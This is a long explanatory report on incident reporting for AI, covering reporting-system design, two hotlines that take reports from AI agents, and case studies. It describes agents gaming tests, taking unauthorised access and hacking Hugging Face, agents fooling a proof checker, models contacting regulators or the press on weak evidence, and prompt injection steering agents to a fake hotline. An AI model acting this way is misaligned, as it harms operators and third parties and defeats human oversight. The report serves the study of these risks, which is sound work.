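# Incident reporting for AI by humans and AI agents: how shared reporting systems take in, check and publish reports

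## What an incident report is and what a reporting system has to decide

An incident report is an account of something that went wrong, or nearly did, sent to a person or body that can act on it. Hospitals, airlines and nuclear plants have collected such reports for decades to learn how failures happen and sometimes to hold someone responsible. The practice is new in artificial intelligence. Volunteers run a few public databases, a few governments require AI companies to report incidents, and since 2026 some services have accepted reports from AI agents as well as people. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks on its own using tools such as a browser, a command line or other software. Its operator is the person or organisation that runs it and sets its task.

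### Incidents, near misses and flaws

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or crossed a limit set for it. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) gives the example of a system that makes a political deepfake for a user, which social media platforms take down before it spreads. A flaw is a property of the system that can lead to incidents, whether or not one has happened yet. Usually only experts who look for flaws, for instance by deliberately attacking the system, find them before they hurt anyone, while an incident may be obvious to any user present.

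Definitions differ on whether an event must cause harm to count as an incident. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the definitions in use. The AI Incident Database, a public collection that volunteers help to edit, includes "near harm". The definitions used by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, and the European Union's AI Act both require that harm has occurred. Wei and Heim treat a near miss as one kind of incident.

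The choice matters because near misses are probably far more common than harm. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which fewer than 1% of reported safety incidents did major harm and 82% did none. Nobody has shown that AI failures follow the same proportions, but if they come close, a system that accepts only reports of harm will leave out most of the incidents people could learn from. Accepting every report, however, will give reviewers much more to read.

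### An invented case

Alder, an imaginary small software company, maintains a file-transfer tool that two other firms, Birch and Cedar, use. Alder's coding agent is reading several thousand lines of the tool's log to find a bug it has to fix. A few of those lines show that one of Birch's agents used an access key that nobody had given it and read a folder of Cedar's files.

Alder's engineer has not read the log. She has only an automatic email about a login from an unfamiliar address, which seems odd to her, and she wants to report it. Her agent also proposes to file a report after it finishes the bug fix.

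Birch's agent crossed a limit, so this is an incident even if Cedar lost nothing. Under the OECD's definition, the answer would depend on whether reading the files had, for example, harmed Cedar's property or broken a law that protects its intellectual property.

### The claim, the check and the record

An incident report is a claim. The engineer can truthfully say that she received a login notice at a certain time. If she writes that someone broke into Cedar, she is guessing, though her guess is nearly right. The agent can claim much more, but its report is unverified until somebody compares it with the log.

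The recipient, the person or body that receives the report, normally begins with triage, a first sorting by urgency and credibility. The recipient then verifies the report by checking that the event happened as the reporter described it. In Alder's case, this would mean obtaining the transfer tool's log and, better still, the agent log at Birch, the stored record of the agent's instructions, output and actions. An investigation can go further and look for causes that neither of Alder's reporters could know, such as whether Cedar had left the key in a shared folder or Birch's agent had searched for one.

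The process ends with a database record, which may cover several reports. Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, found that the AI Incident Database held 2,813 reports in September 2023, which its editors had linked to 547 incidents, or about five reports each. Most of these reports come from the press, so famous incidents gather more of them than obscure ones. The number of reports therefore reflects attention more than how often AI systems fail. A record also does not always mean that someone investigated the incident. The database's definition refers to an "alleged" harm, and although editors review each submission before it appears, reviewing a news article takes much less work than inspecting a company's logs.

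There is no settled view on how much detail an incident report should include. Sidhu and colleagues point out that a reporting system could ask for enough detail to work out the causes of an event, or only enough to decide whether the event deserves a closer look. The second option is much less work for the engineer filing the report.

### Who must report and who may

In work for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, Dixon and Frase divide reporting to outside bodies into three kinds. In mandatory reporting, the law obliges organisations to report certain incidents, usually to a government agency. Voluntary reporting permits and encourages individuals and groups to report incidents, often under clear guidelines and usually to an agency or a professional body. Citizen reporting is similar but comes from the public, journalists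 and watchdog organisations. The scheme excludes complaints that customers send to a company about its product.

CSET proposes running all three together, because each has gaps. American health care relied on voluntary reporting, and as a result some incidents went unreported and analysts could not compare the data. Citizen databases depend on volunteers and press coverage. Mandatory reporting covers only the organisations and events that a law names, and companies can use its exact wording to avoid reporting. Wei and Heim describe research on American state laws that exempted encrypted data from the duty to report a breach. Companies did not report breaches in which the thief had also taken the encryption key. In states that changed the law to cover these breaches, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%.

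Dixon and Frase call the hybrid "federated" because a central authority would set minimum requirements and other agencies and organisations would adapt them. A standard classification would make the reports comparable, and an independent agency would investigate the root causes of significant incidents.

This plan depends heavily on the common standard, because more channels bring in more witnesses but can also scatter the evidence. Wei and Heim point to American cybersecurity, where 22 federal agencies have at least 45 reporting requirements between them, some duplicating others. Dixon and Frase make a reasonable case for having a common standard, but they left its detailed content to later work, so they have not shown that a single form can serve a hospital and a software firm equally well.

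Alder's engineer would count as a voluntary or citizen reporter, since a reporting duty on AI developers would hardly apply to a small company that only noticed something. Her agent has no obvious place in the definitions, which date from March 2024 and cover organisations, individuals and the public.

### Who learns the reporter's name

A report can be anonymous, meaning the recipient does not know who sent it, or confidential, meaning the recipient knows who sent it but does not disclose it. In what Wei and Heim call an open system, everyone who receives the information also learns who supplied it.

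Whether a report is public is separate from whether it is anonymous, though people often confuse the two. A system can publish an anonymous report or keep a signed one private. Some systems let the reporter request publication by setting a public flag. Others publish only after de-identification, which removes details that would show who reported the incident or who was involved. In coordinated disclosure, the reporter or recipient tells the affected makers privately first, then tells the public after a fix or an agreed delay.

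Fear of exposure is one of the main reasons people do not report incidents. In a survey of health-care providers that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report if courts could not demand the reports as evidence. Anonymity reduces that fear, though some of it persists even in anonymous systems. But a recipient who cannot reach the reporter may be unable to follow up. If Alder's engineer left out her name, the recipient would have one login notice and nobody to ask about it. Even if the agent sent the log lines without a name, Birch could probably work out where they came from, because few companies can read that log.

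### Seven design decisions

Wei and Heim listed what the designer of any such system has to decide. They started with 22 industries in which failures can be dangerous, kept the nine with well-documented reporting systems, and looked for the features on which those systems differ. The nine are nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare.

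| Dimension | The choice |
|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning from failures, or holding someone accountable for harm |
| Actors | Who submits reports and who receives them |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security |
| Level of risk materialisation | How far things had gone: a hazard in the system, a hazard exposed to the world, a near miss, or harm |
| Enforcement | Voluntary, or mandatory by law |
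| Anonymity | Open, confidential or anonymous |
| Post-reporting actions | Sharing with trusted parties, disclosure to the public or those affected, an audit, or regulatory action such as a fine |

These choices constrain one another, and the clearest conflict is in the first row. A company that expects a fine will not voluntarily report its own mistakes, so a regulator that wants candid reports has to give up some of its power to punish or let another body collect the reports. Wei and Heim found few systems that pursue both goals, and they suggest building a separate system for each.

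The third row is awkward for Alder because an AI system did something wrong to an outside party, which looks like a safety matter, but did it with a key it should not have had, which looks like a security matter. The difference affects publication, since publicizing a safety hazard helps others avoid it, while publicizing a security weakness may help others exploit it. Wei and Heim deal mainly with safety and rights, and their case studies are American, so their advice only partly fits an event like this one. They also did not weigh whether reporting systems are worth their cost.

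Many earlier proposals left out parts of this list. Wei and Heim reviewed 30 articles on AI incident reporting and found only three that addressed all seven dimensions. Twenty-one did not discuss whether reporters would be anonymous, and 14 did not discuss what would happen after a report came in.

### What to ask of a reporter

Sidhu and colleagues turn from the system to the form itself and propose five principles.

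- *Iterative*: the reporter marks a report as initial, follow-up or final, and the recipient gives it an identification number that links the later ones to it.
- *Pragmatic*: the first report covers only what a reporter can reasonably supply, and technical detail can follow.
- *Epistemically transparent*: the reporter marks entries as known, estimated or unknown.
- *Unambiguous*: questions use precise wording and suggest factors to consider, so that nobody has to guess what "likely cause" means.
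- *Analysable*: software can read the finished report, which allows researchers to sort and compare many of them.

The third would help Alder's engineer most. She could enter the login time as known and nearly everything else as unknown, so the recipient would not mistake her hunch for an observation. The template that Sidhu and colleagues attach to the principles also has a useful instruction to describe what the system did and leave causal explanations out of that field. But it has starred fields for a surname and first name, which neither an anonymous reporter nor an agent could fill in honestly.

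### The agent as a witness

Reports matter because automatic monitoring misses things. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. But people miss things too, and agents now handle much material that no person reads, such as long logs, error output and messages from other agents. At Alder, the decisive evidence was a few lines among thousands, and only the agent had read them.

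In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) made an early proposal that agents as well as humans should report incidents. (Kevin Wei is also an author of the design framework.) The company that deploys an agent can watch what the agent does, but if the agent passes malicious code or instructions to someone else's agent, the company can't see the resulting damage. Some agents run on their owner's own computer, where no company can monitor them. In both situations, whoever is dealing with the agent is best placed to notice a problem, and that may well be another agent. In January 2025, Chan, Wei and colleagues observed that existing AI reporting programmes collected information only from humans.

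They say a reporting system needs three things. Agents and other reporters need tools to gather information about an incident and file a report. The recipient needs a way to pick out the informative reports and keep spurious ones from flooding the system. The system also needs methods of analysing and answering reports that still work when there are a great many of them.

The second requirement is the hardest to meet, because an agent can write a persuasive report of an incident that never happened in a few seconds. Chan and colleagues note that an attacker could send such reports deliberately to distract regulators from a real incident. They consider tying each agent to a person or company that can answer for it, which would help with spam but make it harder for an agent to report anonymously. They leave open how recipients should manage the influx of reports. They also note that a report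 about an unidentified agent may give an investigator little useful information. Alder doesn't have this problem, because the log shows whose agent it was.

Existing systems can be compared through four questions: who may report, who sees the report, who checks it, and what the reporter hears back. The first three follow fairly directly from Wei and Heim's dimensions, but the fourth has no dimension of its own, because none of their post-reporting actions is simply a reply to the reporter. Alder's engineer might find it useful just to learn that her login notice and someone else's log entries concern the same event. Her agent's task may have ended by the time a reply arrives, in which case the reply would have to go to her.

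## Two hotlines that take reports from AI agents

In September 2026 the press began to cover two websites that accept reports from AI agents about other agents' misbehaviour. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, runs one of them, the AI Contact Hotline. The other is agenthotline.ai. Euronews' *Got a rogue AI?* (2026) links both to a series of incidents. An article on the French site Developpez, *Les agents d'IA disposent désormais de plateformes sur lesquelles faire des dénonciations*, describes such incidents, in which agents secretly teamed up to cheat on tests, escaped from servers, or carried on unauthorised cyber operations for weeks without any human noticing.

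Greenblatt had investigated one such incident. Agents run by OpenAI had spent several days hacking Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and had used an unapproved message board to coordinate the attack. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* sets out what Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) learned over six days at OpenAI's offices. The Ukrainian news outlet РБК-Україна reports in *"Гаряча лінія" для штучного інтелекту* that a few of the agents considered raising the alarm, but none did. A hotline can't make an agent raise the alarm, but it does give agents an address to write to.

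### Sending a report to the AI Contact Hotline

Many agents work in a sandbox, an environment in which the operator limits what the agent can reach. Greenblatt's hotline suits agents whose sandbox lets them open web pages but do nothing else online.

An AI agent can report to the AI Contact Hotline using only a GET request, the kind a computer sends to open a web page. Submitting a form or uploading a file normally takes a POST request, which carries data separately from the address. To file a report, the agent writes a short account of what it saw, puts the text into the web address and requests the page at that address. The hotline's server receives the report as part of the address.

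An agent can also encrypt its report before sending it. Greenblatt publishes a public key for each of two common encryption programs, age and GPG. Anyone can use a public key to scramble a message, but only the holder of the matching private key can read it. Greenblatt keeps his private keys on a YubiKey, a small hardware device. He posts the public keys on the hotline, on his profile at the code-sharing site GitHub and on his forum profile, and he warns readers not to trust them if the copies differ. An intruder who took over the hotline could replace a key there, but a sender who compared the copies would notice the change.

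Encryption keeps everyone except Greenblatt from reading the report. But encrypted text is longer than plain text, and software limits the length of the web address that carries it, so an encrypted report has to be brief. An agent that can open pages but can't run an encryption program has to send plain text. This is most likely for agents in tight sandboxes.

Greenblatt's hotline is only for AIs, though some press reports have said that both hotlines take reports from people. On his forum profile he writes "Don't use this if you aren't an AI" and asks humans to message him on the forum instead. A page request doesn't show whether a person or an agent sent it, so he relies on people to follow the rule.

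The hotline is easy to understand because one named person reads the reports, and he has investigated a serious incident himself. But he can't make anyone answer him. He could study the Hugging Face attack because OpenAI gave him and his two colleagues access, and a company with more to hide could refuse. Reports are also of little use if he doesn't have time to read them.

Replying to an agent's report is harder than receiving it, because the agent usually has no inbox and may have stopped running by the time the hotline replies. The hotline could give the agent a private web address where the two can keep exchanging messages. The agent could save that address in its notes, and a later agent or the engineer could continue the conversation. But anyone else who found the address in those notes could also read the exchange and add messages in the agent's name.

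### Sending a report to agenthotline.ai

Agenthotline.ai serves agents with full access to the internet. According to РБК-Україна, which draws on an article by the technology news site TechCrunch, the agent files a report by running a one-line command that contains the report's text. The command uses curl, a common program for sending and fetching data over the web. The agent doesn't need a browser or an email account.

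Because curl can send a POST request, the report travels in the body of the request rather than in the web address. This leaves room for a longer account and keeps the text out of the many logs that record web addresses but not request bodies.

An agent with this much access could often find another way to contact a person, so the main benefit is convenience. An agent in the middle of a task may be more likely to send one line than to set up an email account. The same convenience helps anyone who wants to flood a hotline with false reports, the danger that Chan and colleagues raised. *Les agents d'IA disposent désormais de plateformes sur lesquelles faire des dénonciations* includes satirists' jokes that the humans would need other AI systems to sort the calls, leaving robots to complain about robots to robots.

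An agent can use a hotline only if it knows about it, so the developer or operator has to put the address in the agent's instructions, along with a threshold for reporting. A threshold of "anything suspicious" would produce a report on every failed login. Limiting reports to proven harm would leave out near misses, and an agent can rarely prove harm anyway. A workable threshold probably refers to things an agent can observe, such as another agent using access that nobody gave it, hiding its actions from its operator, or tampering with the test that scores it. The instructions should also list what to leave out of a report, which may matter more than the threshold.

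### Alder's report

Alder's engineer can't use the AI Contact Hotline. She could message Greenblatt on the forum, but a single email about an odd login would give him almost nothing to act on. If the press is right that agenthotline.ai accepts reports from people, she could send the same notice there, but it would be no more useful.

Her agent could use either service. If it has full internet access, as many coding agents do, it could finish the bug fix and then send agenthotline.ai a single line of text giving the date and saying that one of Birch's agents used an access key nobody had given it and read a folder of Cedar's files. If Alder had let the agent only open web pages, it could send Greenblatt a shorter version in a web address.

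The recipient would then have to check a claim from an unknown sender about three companies, without access to the transfer tool's log or Birch's agent log. If the report names a contact at Alder, the recipient can ask for the relevant log lines and learn within a day whether the event took place. Without a contact, the recipient can write to Birch, which has a strong incentive to deny the event, or to Cedar, which may know nothing about it.

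The contact's name therefore helps the report more than any amount of detail from the agent. Naming the engineer also means she has to know about the report. At Alder this is easy, because the agent proposes to file and she can approve. An agent that reports without telling anyone can still give her name, but she won't know why a stranger is writing to ask about Cedar's files.

Greenblatt would probably be more interested in how Birch's agent got the key than in Cedar's folder. He might ask Birch, which could check the agent log and tell him if it were willing. Cedar has a more urgent and much simpler need, which is to cancel the key. The people running a hotline for AI misbehaviour can research the incident very well and still forget to warn the company whose files the agent read.

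### How a reporting channel can leak an operator's data

The log lines that prove the case contain Cedar's folder names, the times its staff log in and perhaps the access key. Alder's agent is reporting that another agent took Cedar's confidential information, but if it pastes these lines into the report, it also discloses Cedar's confidential information to a stranger. Alder may then have broken its contracts with both customers, even though its agent was only supposed to fix a bug.

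Plain-text reports to Greenblatt's hotline carry an extra risk because the web address contains the report. The agent's own software, Alder's network equipment and the hotline's server may all store the full address. Months later, a contractor at Alder with permission to read network logs could come across the report.

Operators who allow page requests but block uploads often do so to stop data from leaving. An agent can still send data out by putting it in a web address, because a website can record any address that a visitor requests. This was possible before Greenblatt's hotline, when an operator who saw an agent putting long strings of text into web addresses could treat it as a theft in progress. Now the agent might be making a responsible report, and if it encrypted the text, the operator can't tell which it was.

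A fake hotline is a worse problem. An attacker could set up a lookalike site and hide an instruction in a web page, error message or log, telling any agent that reads it to report to that site. Security researchers call this prompt injection, because the agent treats an outsider's text as if it came from its operator. An agent that fell for it would collect the most sensitive details it could find and send them to the attacker. Greenblatt's matching keys help an agent that already knows it wants to write to Greenblatt, but not one whose only source is the planted text.

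Agents have also reported the people they work for. Dubach's *Your AI Assistant Might Rat You Out* describes the uproar after Anthropic disclosed that its Claude Opus 4 model might contact the press or regulators if it judged a user's conduct immoral. Dubach thinks most of the outrage came from people who had misunderstood the conditions this required. But he also cites an experiment by Simon Willison, who gave various models evidence of fraud and an email tool and concluded that nearly all of them would report it. These tests were staged, so they don't establish how often this happens in ordinary work, but they give an operator good reason to ask what an agent with a hotline's address will send there.

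One answer is to keep reports inside the company. *AIs as Whistleblowers*, an essay arguing for such reporting, describes an agent that sends evidence through its company's internal whistleblowing channel without notifying the user. The data stays inside the company, and a guilty user gets no warning. This would work well at Alder, which did nothing wrong and can contact both customers itself, but badly at Birch if its managers had told the agent to get into Cedar's files, because the report might go to those same managers. Outside hotlines are most valuable in that situation, which is also when the operator most wants to block them.

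A sensible compromise is to keep outside reports short. The agent sends the kind of event, the date, the agent involved and a contact person, and leaves out keys, file contents and copied log lines. Sidhu and colleagues recommended a short first report to save the reporter work, and a short report also reveals less. The recipient can then ask for the log, and a human at Alder can remove Cedar's secrets before sending it. However, a short report is harder to assess, and a recipient with many reports to read may discard it. Alder would also need software that checks outgoing reports for keys and customer names, since the agent will sometimes include them despite instructions not to.

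### Who should control the public flag

The public flag is fairly simple when the reporter is human, because the person who sets it usually knows what harm publication could do and can take responsibility for the decision. When the reporter is an agent, at least three parties could decide whether to set the flag: the agent, its operator and the service.

Suppose Alder's agent sets the flag and the hotline publishes the report at once. Readers see the claim that Birch's agent broke into Cedar's files before anyone has checked it. Some will assume that Cedar has weak security, and a few may try to get in the same way. If the report is wrong, a correction will reach fewer people than the accusation.

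If the report instead stays private for good, Cedar might never hear about the key. Other companies that run the same agent as Birch would get no warning, and researchers could not count the event. Nobody outside could tell whether the recipient had read the report.

The one large advantage of private reports is that they can contain better evidence. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* points out that existing incident reporting relies largely on public data and so leaves out sensitive material such as an agent's browser history or its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out as it works). At Birch, that material would show whether the agent had gone looking for the key. Birch might show it to a trusted investigator but would almost certainly not post it online.

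Companies left to choose the timing tend to publish late and leave a lot out. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* describes Manifold Security's ledger of 59 publicly reported incidents between July 2025 and September 2026 in which agents took harmful actions that their operators had not intended. The median time from the first action to the company's disclosure was 70 days. Only 24% of the incidents came with a full account of the root cause, and only 12% with the exact model and version of the agent. Manifold sells AI security products, so it has an interest in the topic. Its ledger also can't include incidents that companies never disclosed, so the true picture is probably worse.

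The argument against letting an agent's flag take effect by itself is strong. The agent has read the evidence, but it doesn't know what Alder has promised its customers, and a planted instruction could lead it to publish. Nobody can undo a publication once other people have copied it.

Alder knows its contracts, but it would prefer not to embarrass a customer. Giving the operator a veto would be even worse if the report came from another of Birch's own agents, because Birch would then decide whether to publish a report about itself. The service has less at stake and can compare reports from different sources, but it can't tell which details in a log are confidential, and its staff may be one busy researcher.

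Enkrypt AI, an AI security company, runs the *Agent Incident Registry* and controls what it publishes. Submitters must link to a source that the registry can fetch, such as a court filing or a researcher's account, and the registry quarantines anything it can't verify. Submitters decide only whether their own names appear, and anyone who leaves the name field blank is asked about it before publication. The source requirement protects Birch from unfounded accusations, but it would also keep Alder's report out of the registry, since no public source for it exists.

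A hotline would do better to treat the flag as a request. The agent can set it and the operator can point out details that should be removed, but the service decides whether to publish. An operator accused in the report can reply but has no say in whether it is published. This takes staff time, and a hotline that can't spare it should keep every report private and tell reporters so at the start.

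Reports would then be private by default and released after a delay. Jack Nelson, the chief information security officer of the software company Ivanti, told IT Brew that protecting customers comes first, which may mean contacting the software's users before the public. In the invented case, the recipient would write to Cedar the same day, then to Birch, and would publish once Cedar had cancelled the key. Hal Lonas, chief technology officer of the identity verification company Trulioo, would let the delay vary with the type of incident and the time a repair takes. That seems right, provided the service also sets a final date, because otherwise Birch could keep delaying publication by claiming to need more time.

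Later release mostly deals with the danger of exposing a weakness, because Cedar has time to close the gap. It helps less with a false accusation. If Birch refuses to open its agent log and Alder's engineer never replies, the report will still be unverified after 90 days. The service could then publish only that an agent had reported an event of this type, on roughly this date, and that nobody had confirmed it. Researchers could count that entry without Birch being named. For reports it does confirm, the service could name the agent and the model, which other operators need to know.

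Delaying publication doesn't help companies that are easy to identify either. Birch could probably recognise Alder's report even in an entry with no names. The service can wait until it has several similar reports and publish them together. If the event is rare, collecting enough reports could take years, and the service would have to choose between protecting Alder's privacy and warning everyone else.

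### Lionel Levine's objection

Lionel Levine, a mathematics professor at Cornell University, objects to the idea behind the hotlines because training AI systems to monitor each other constantly risks producing total automated surveillance, РБК-Україна reports. He wants developers to build in good patterns of collective behaviour and cooperation instead of an atmosphere of distrust. Others have jokingly compared the hotlines to the Stasi, the East German secret police. Begeek's *Des hotlines pour que les IA puissent dénoncer d’autres IA* (2026) raises a similar doubt about how mutual surveillance would affect cooperation between agents.

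The worry is more serious than the jokes suggest, largely because it also affects the people who work with the agents. Agents read email, documents and chat messages, so an agent that watches other agents closely will see what those people write, and some of it will end up in its reports. A developer who rewarded agents for each report would make this worse, since the agents would learn to look for offences and perhaps to invent them. Even without false reports, agents that expected others to report them might share less information or learn to hide what they were doing. *Les agents d'IA disposent désormais de plateformes sur lesquelles faire des dénonciations* raises the possibility that misbehaving agents could learn to recognise a report and block their peers from sending it.

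The best reply is that an agent can report something it came across without having searched for it. Alder's agent was looking for a bug and read the lines about Birch because they were in the log. An accountant who finds a forged invoice while doing the books can likewise report it without spying on the office. A rule that allows agents to report serious misconduct they meet in the course of their work adds no surveillance, and it fits Levine's wish for cooperation fairly well. Birch's agent had stopped cooperating when it used the key, and telling Cedar helps look after someone who shares the same system.

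A second reply is that much of the watching already happens. *AIs as Whistleblowers* notes that AI systems inside companies can read files and workplace messages, and that AI monitors can read the logs of human users and other AI systems. A hotline adds a place to send what they find. But the essay also suggests that developers could likely train these systems to investigate evidence of misconduct further before reporting it. An agent trained this way would search more files because it had a suspicion, and Levine's description would then be accurate.

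The reply works only for a narrow kind of hotline. A service can stay narrow by refusing reports that an agent went looking for, asking for reports about agents rather than their users, and deleting personal details on arrival. Developers can avoid rewarding agents for the number of reports they file. These measures do not bind a company that wants its agents to watch its staff, and such a company would not need a public hotline to do it. Levine's objection is strongest against training agents to watch staff, which no recipient of reports can control.

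## Whether AI agents report what they see, and whether they can be believed

A hotline is useful only if agents write to it and what they write is mostly true. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face gives the best evidence on whether agents will write to one, because Wijk and colleagues could read the reasoning the agents wrote down during the attack.

### The silence of the Hugging Face agents

OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skill. Each agent had to work alone and break into a target program through one particular weakness. The test's makers estimate that this is impossible for 30% to 40% of the targets. Agents began looking for ways to cheat, and about 1,200 of them posted more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, mostly to find out how the automatic scorer would mark their work.

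Many of the agents knew this was not allowed and wrote so in their reasoning. One justified continuing by writing, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

Wijk and colleagues had an AI model search about 1,300 transcripts, each the log of a single agent run, for any agent that warned a human or considered doing so. The search returned ten passages, of which between three and six were genuine (some press accounts give five or six). In those, the agent considered warning a human but did not do it. Even if all six are counted, fewer than one agent in 200 considered it.

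The agents left some record of their reasoning. One considered reporting exposed credentials but decided that this wasn't its task. Another recognised a serious breach at Hugging Face, considered whom it could notify, and noted that there was no user. A third saw a private key in some logs and called for urgent containment, but it posted this on the message board used by the agents running the attack.

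The second reason is partly fair, because an agent in an automated test has no person to talk to. But the agents who gave this reason didn't look for another way to reach someone. The group had even obtained somebody's email credentials, and one agent suggested politely messaging a researcher to ask for access to a dataset. Another agent vetoed the idea as unwanted contact with a real person. Using those credentials to warn Hugging Face would have been a further breach, so an address the agents were free to write to, such as a hotline's, would have removed one excuse.

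It would not have helped with the other two. An agent that thinks reporting is somebody else's job needs its operator to tell it otherwise. The great majority of the agents gave no excuse for not reporting, because the idea of telling a human never came up.

An agent can refuse to take part in harmful activity without reporting it. One agent worked out that another was uploading malicious files, called the activity malicious and stayed away from it, but did not tell any human.

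How the agents saw one another may explain some of this. They called each other peers, and several gave up their own chance of passing the test to run an experiment for the rest. An agent with doubts could raise them on the board, where it would find hundreds of others that had already decided to go on. This is a guess that Wijk and colleagues did not test.

The count covers only what the agents put into words, and the model that searched for cases could have missed some. *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, an article in The Indian Express, points out that OpenAI set the terms of the investigation and limited it to about a week of a longer episode. The finding that no agent raised the alarm is more reliable than the count of those that considered it. The same article reports that the agents had been breaking into systems for two months without anyone realising,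 which would be odd if one of them had sent a warning.

### Why a DeepMind experiment came out differently

Constantin (2026), in *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them*, reports that Google DeepMind gave 100 agents 71 mathematical conjectures to prove and told them not to cheat. One agent found a way to fool the proof checker, and the trick spread in 27 minutes. About a quarter of the agents reported the cheating.

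Google's and OpenAI's agents worked under such different conditions that the gap between a quarter and one in 200 doesn't show that Google's are more honest.

The most obvious difference is that DeepMind's agents had somewhere to report problems. *Can AI agents police each other?* (Kumari, 2026) describes a public board, private messages and a feedback system for reporting bugs or concerns. OpenAI's agents had no approved way to talk to one another. Using their board broke the rules, so an agent that reported the cheating it saw there would have had to admit to being on the board.

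The agents' incentives also differed. DeepMind's agents competed for a limited stock of problems, so every false proof took one away from an honest agent. The Indian Express' *AI agents cheat, can they also catch cheaters?* reports that resistance grew as the unsolved problems ran out. In the OpenAI test, each agent had its own target, so no agent on the board lost anything when another cheated, and a method of cheating that worked for one would probably have worked for all of them.

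The two studies also looked for different behaviour. The protests in the DeepMind experiment included warnings to other agents, boycotts and formal complaints. Wijk and colleagues searched for warnings to humans or to someone outside. The agent that called on the board to contain a leaked key might well have counted as a whistleblower in the DeepMind experiment.

The DeepMind researchers argue that developers should give agents channels that people can monitor, because agents without them will build their own. The OpenAI agents did build their own, so the advice seems sound. But it rests on one experiment in which every agent ran on the same model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the whistleblowers already had access to a complaints system.

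Alder's agent is in some ways closer to the DeepMind setting. It has an engineer to tell, it broke no rule by reading the log, and it gains nothing from what Birch's agent did, so it is reasonable to expect it to report what it saw.

### Agents that report when they shouldn't

The opposite failure became public first, in the system card (a document on tests and risks) that Anthropic published with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. In some tests, the model had evidence of serious wrongdoing, access to a command line, and an instruction to take initiative or act boldly. It often took drastic steps, such as locking users out of systems or sending bulk emails to journalists and law enforcement. In one example, the model was working for a fictional drug company and wrote to American regulators about falsified trial data. Anthropic warned that such behaviour could misfire if the model had only incomplete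 or misleading evidence.

Theo Browne, a software developer, turned the idea into a benchmark called SnitchBench. It gives a model a messaging tool and internal documents from an invented health-care company that is hiding bad trial results, then counts how often the model contacts the government or the press. One version of the prompt tells the model to act boldly, and another is tamer. Simon Willison's experiment, which Dubach cited to argue that Claude is not the only model that would do this, was a re-creation of SnitchBench.

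These tests give the model obvious evidence of a crime, an email program, and little else to do. Many models will report the crime in this situation, but the tests can't show whether a model would judge a less obvious case correctly.

A later series of tests addresses that question more directly. In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, a tool in which one AI model tests another by acting out invented situations, and its researchers used it to vary the kind of wrongdoing a model came across. Some models tried to report companies for harmless acts, such as releasing clean water into the ocean or putting sugar in sweets. The researchers thought the models were responding more to the pattern of the story than to any harm in it. For example, a memo about secret dumping can suggest wrongdoing even when the water is clean.

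Anyone who receives agents' reports can therefore expect false alarms to cluster around harmless events that look bad in writing. For example, Birch and Cedar might have agreed by phone that Birch's agent would back up the folder with a key that Cedar supplied. The log would show an unfamiliar key and a bulk read of a customer's files, just as it would for a theft.

### Whether an agent should go outside its organisation

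The case for letting agents report to outsiders builds on their access to company files and messages, which *AIs as Whistleblowers* described. If managers are breaking the law, an agent with that access may be the only witness that doesn't profit from it, and an internal report would go back to those managers. The people who could be harmed are also often outside the company. After an internal report, Birch might correct the agent's settings without telling Cedar, which would go on using a key that somebody else had.

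An AI agent usually sees only a small part of a situation and can't call someone to find out more. A company can easily check an internal report by asking the person who set the task, and if the agent was wrong, a few people have lost an hour. A wrong report to the police or a newspaper could get someone fired before anyone has checked it.

Employees who report their employer risk their careers, which puts most of them off making accusations lightly. An agent faces no such risk, and one model may work for thousands of companies at once. If a model handled ten million tasks a day and wrongly reported someone in one of every 100,000, it would make 100 false accusations a day, even though that error rate would be very low for such a difficult judgement.

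Developers have mostly been cautious about letting models report to outsiders. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026 to set out how the company wants the model to behave, tells it to more or less rule out such reporting without authorisation. Anthropic grants that an exemplary human professional might sometimes go further, but says that the model's judgement isn't good enough yet, that mistakes could do great damage, and that society has no arrangements for receiving such reports. Claude may object, decline to continue, or use a reporting channel that someone with the authority to do so has opened to it. The September 2025 version of OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, similarly bars models from making themselves enforcers of law or morality, and lists whistleblowing as an example.

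Anthropic treats misbehaving AI differently from misbehaving people. In Claude's constitution, it asks Claude to report rogue behaviour by other AI systems, or by itself, to the people it works for, even if they haven't asked. Under that rule, an agent on the Hugging Face message board should have told OpenAI. It might not have done so, since those agents also had written rules about their task and spent days getting round them.

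Anthropic's rules greatly limit the reports a hotline can expect from agents. An agent that follows them will write to Greenblatt only if someone with the authority to permit it has done so, and a dishonest operator will never give that permission.

Having agents report internally first still looks like the better rule for now. The tests with clean water and sugar suggest that models can't yet tell real wrongdoing from something that resembles it, and no outside recipient has shown that it could check a hundred accusations a day. But the rule doesn't cover cases where the operator is dishonest. A developer could narrow that gap by authorising agents to report a short list of grave events directly to it, through a channel that operators could not switch off. Operators would then have to trust the developer with whatever their agents sent, and many would object.

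### Proving who sent a report

Anyone can write a message and say it came from Alder's coding agent. Before the recipient investigates what it claims, it helps to know which model wrote the message and who was running that model.

The agents in the Hugging Face attack had the same problem. Their board had no logins, and one agent posted under another's name by mistake, which set off an action that nobody wanted. A different agent worried that someone might do this on purpose. Some agents then began to sign their messages. Each published a public key and used the matching private key to add a signature that any reader could check. Wijk and colleagues found that at least 19 agents posted keys and that the group sent 429 signed messages by 13 July.

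A signature of this kind proves that the same key-holder wrote two messages, but not who the key-holder is, because only the agent's own word linked the first key to that agent. A signature also helps only readers who check it, and at least one agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

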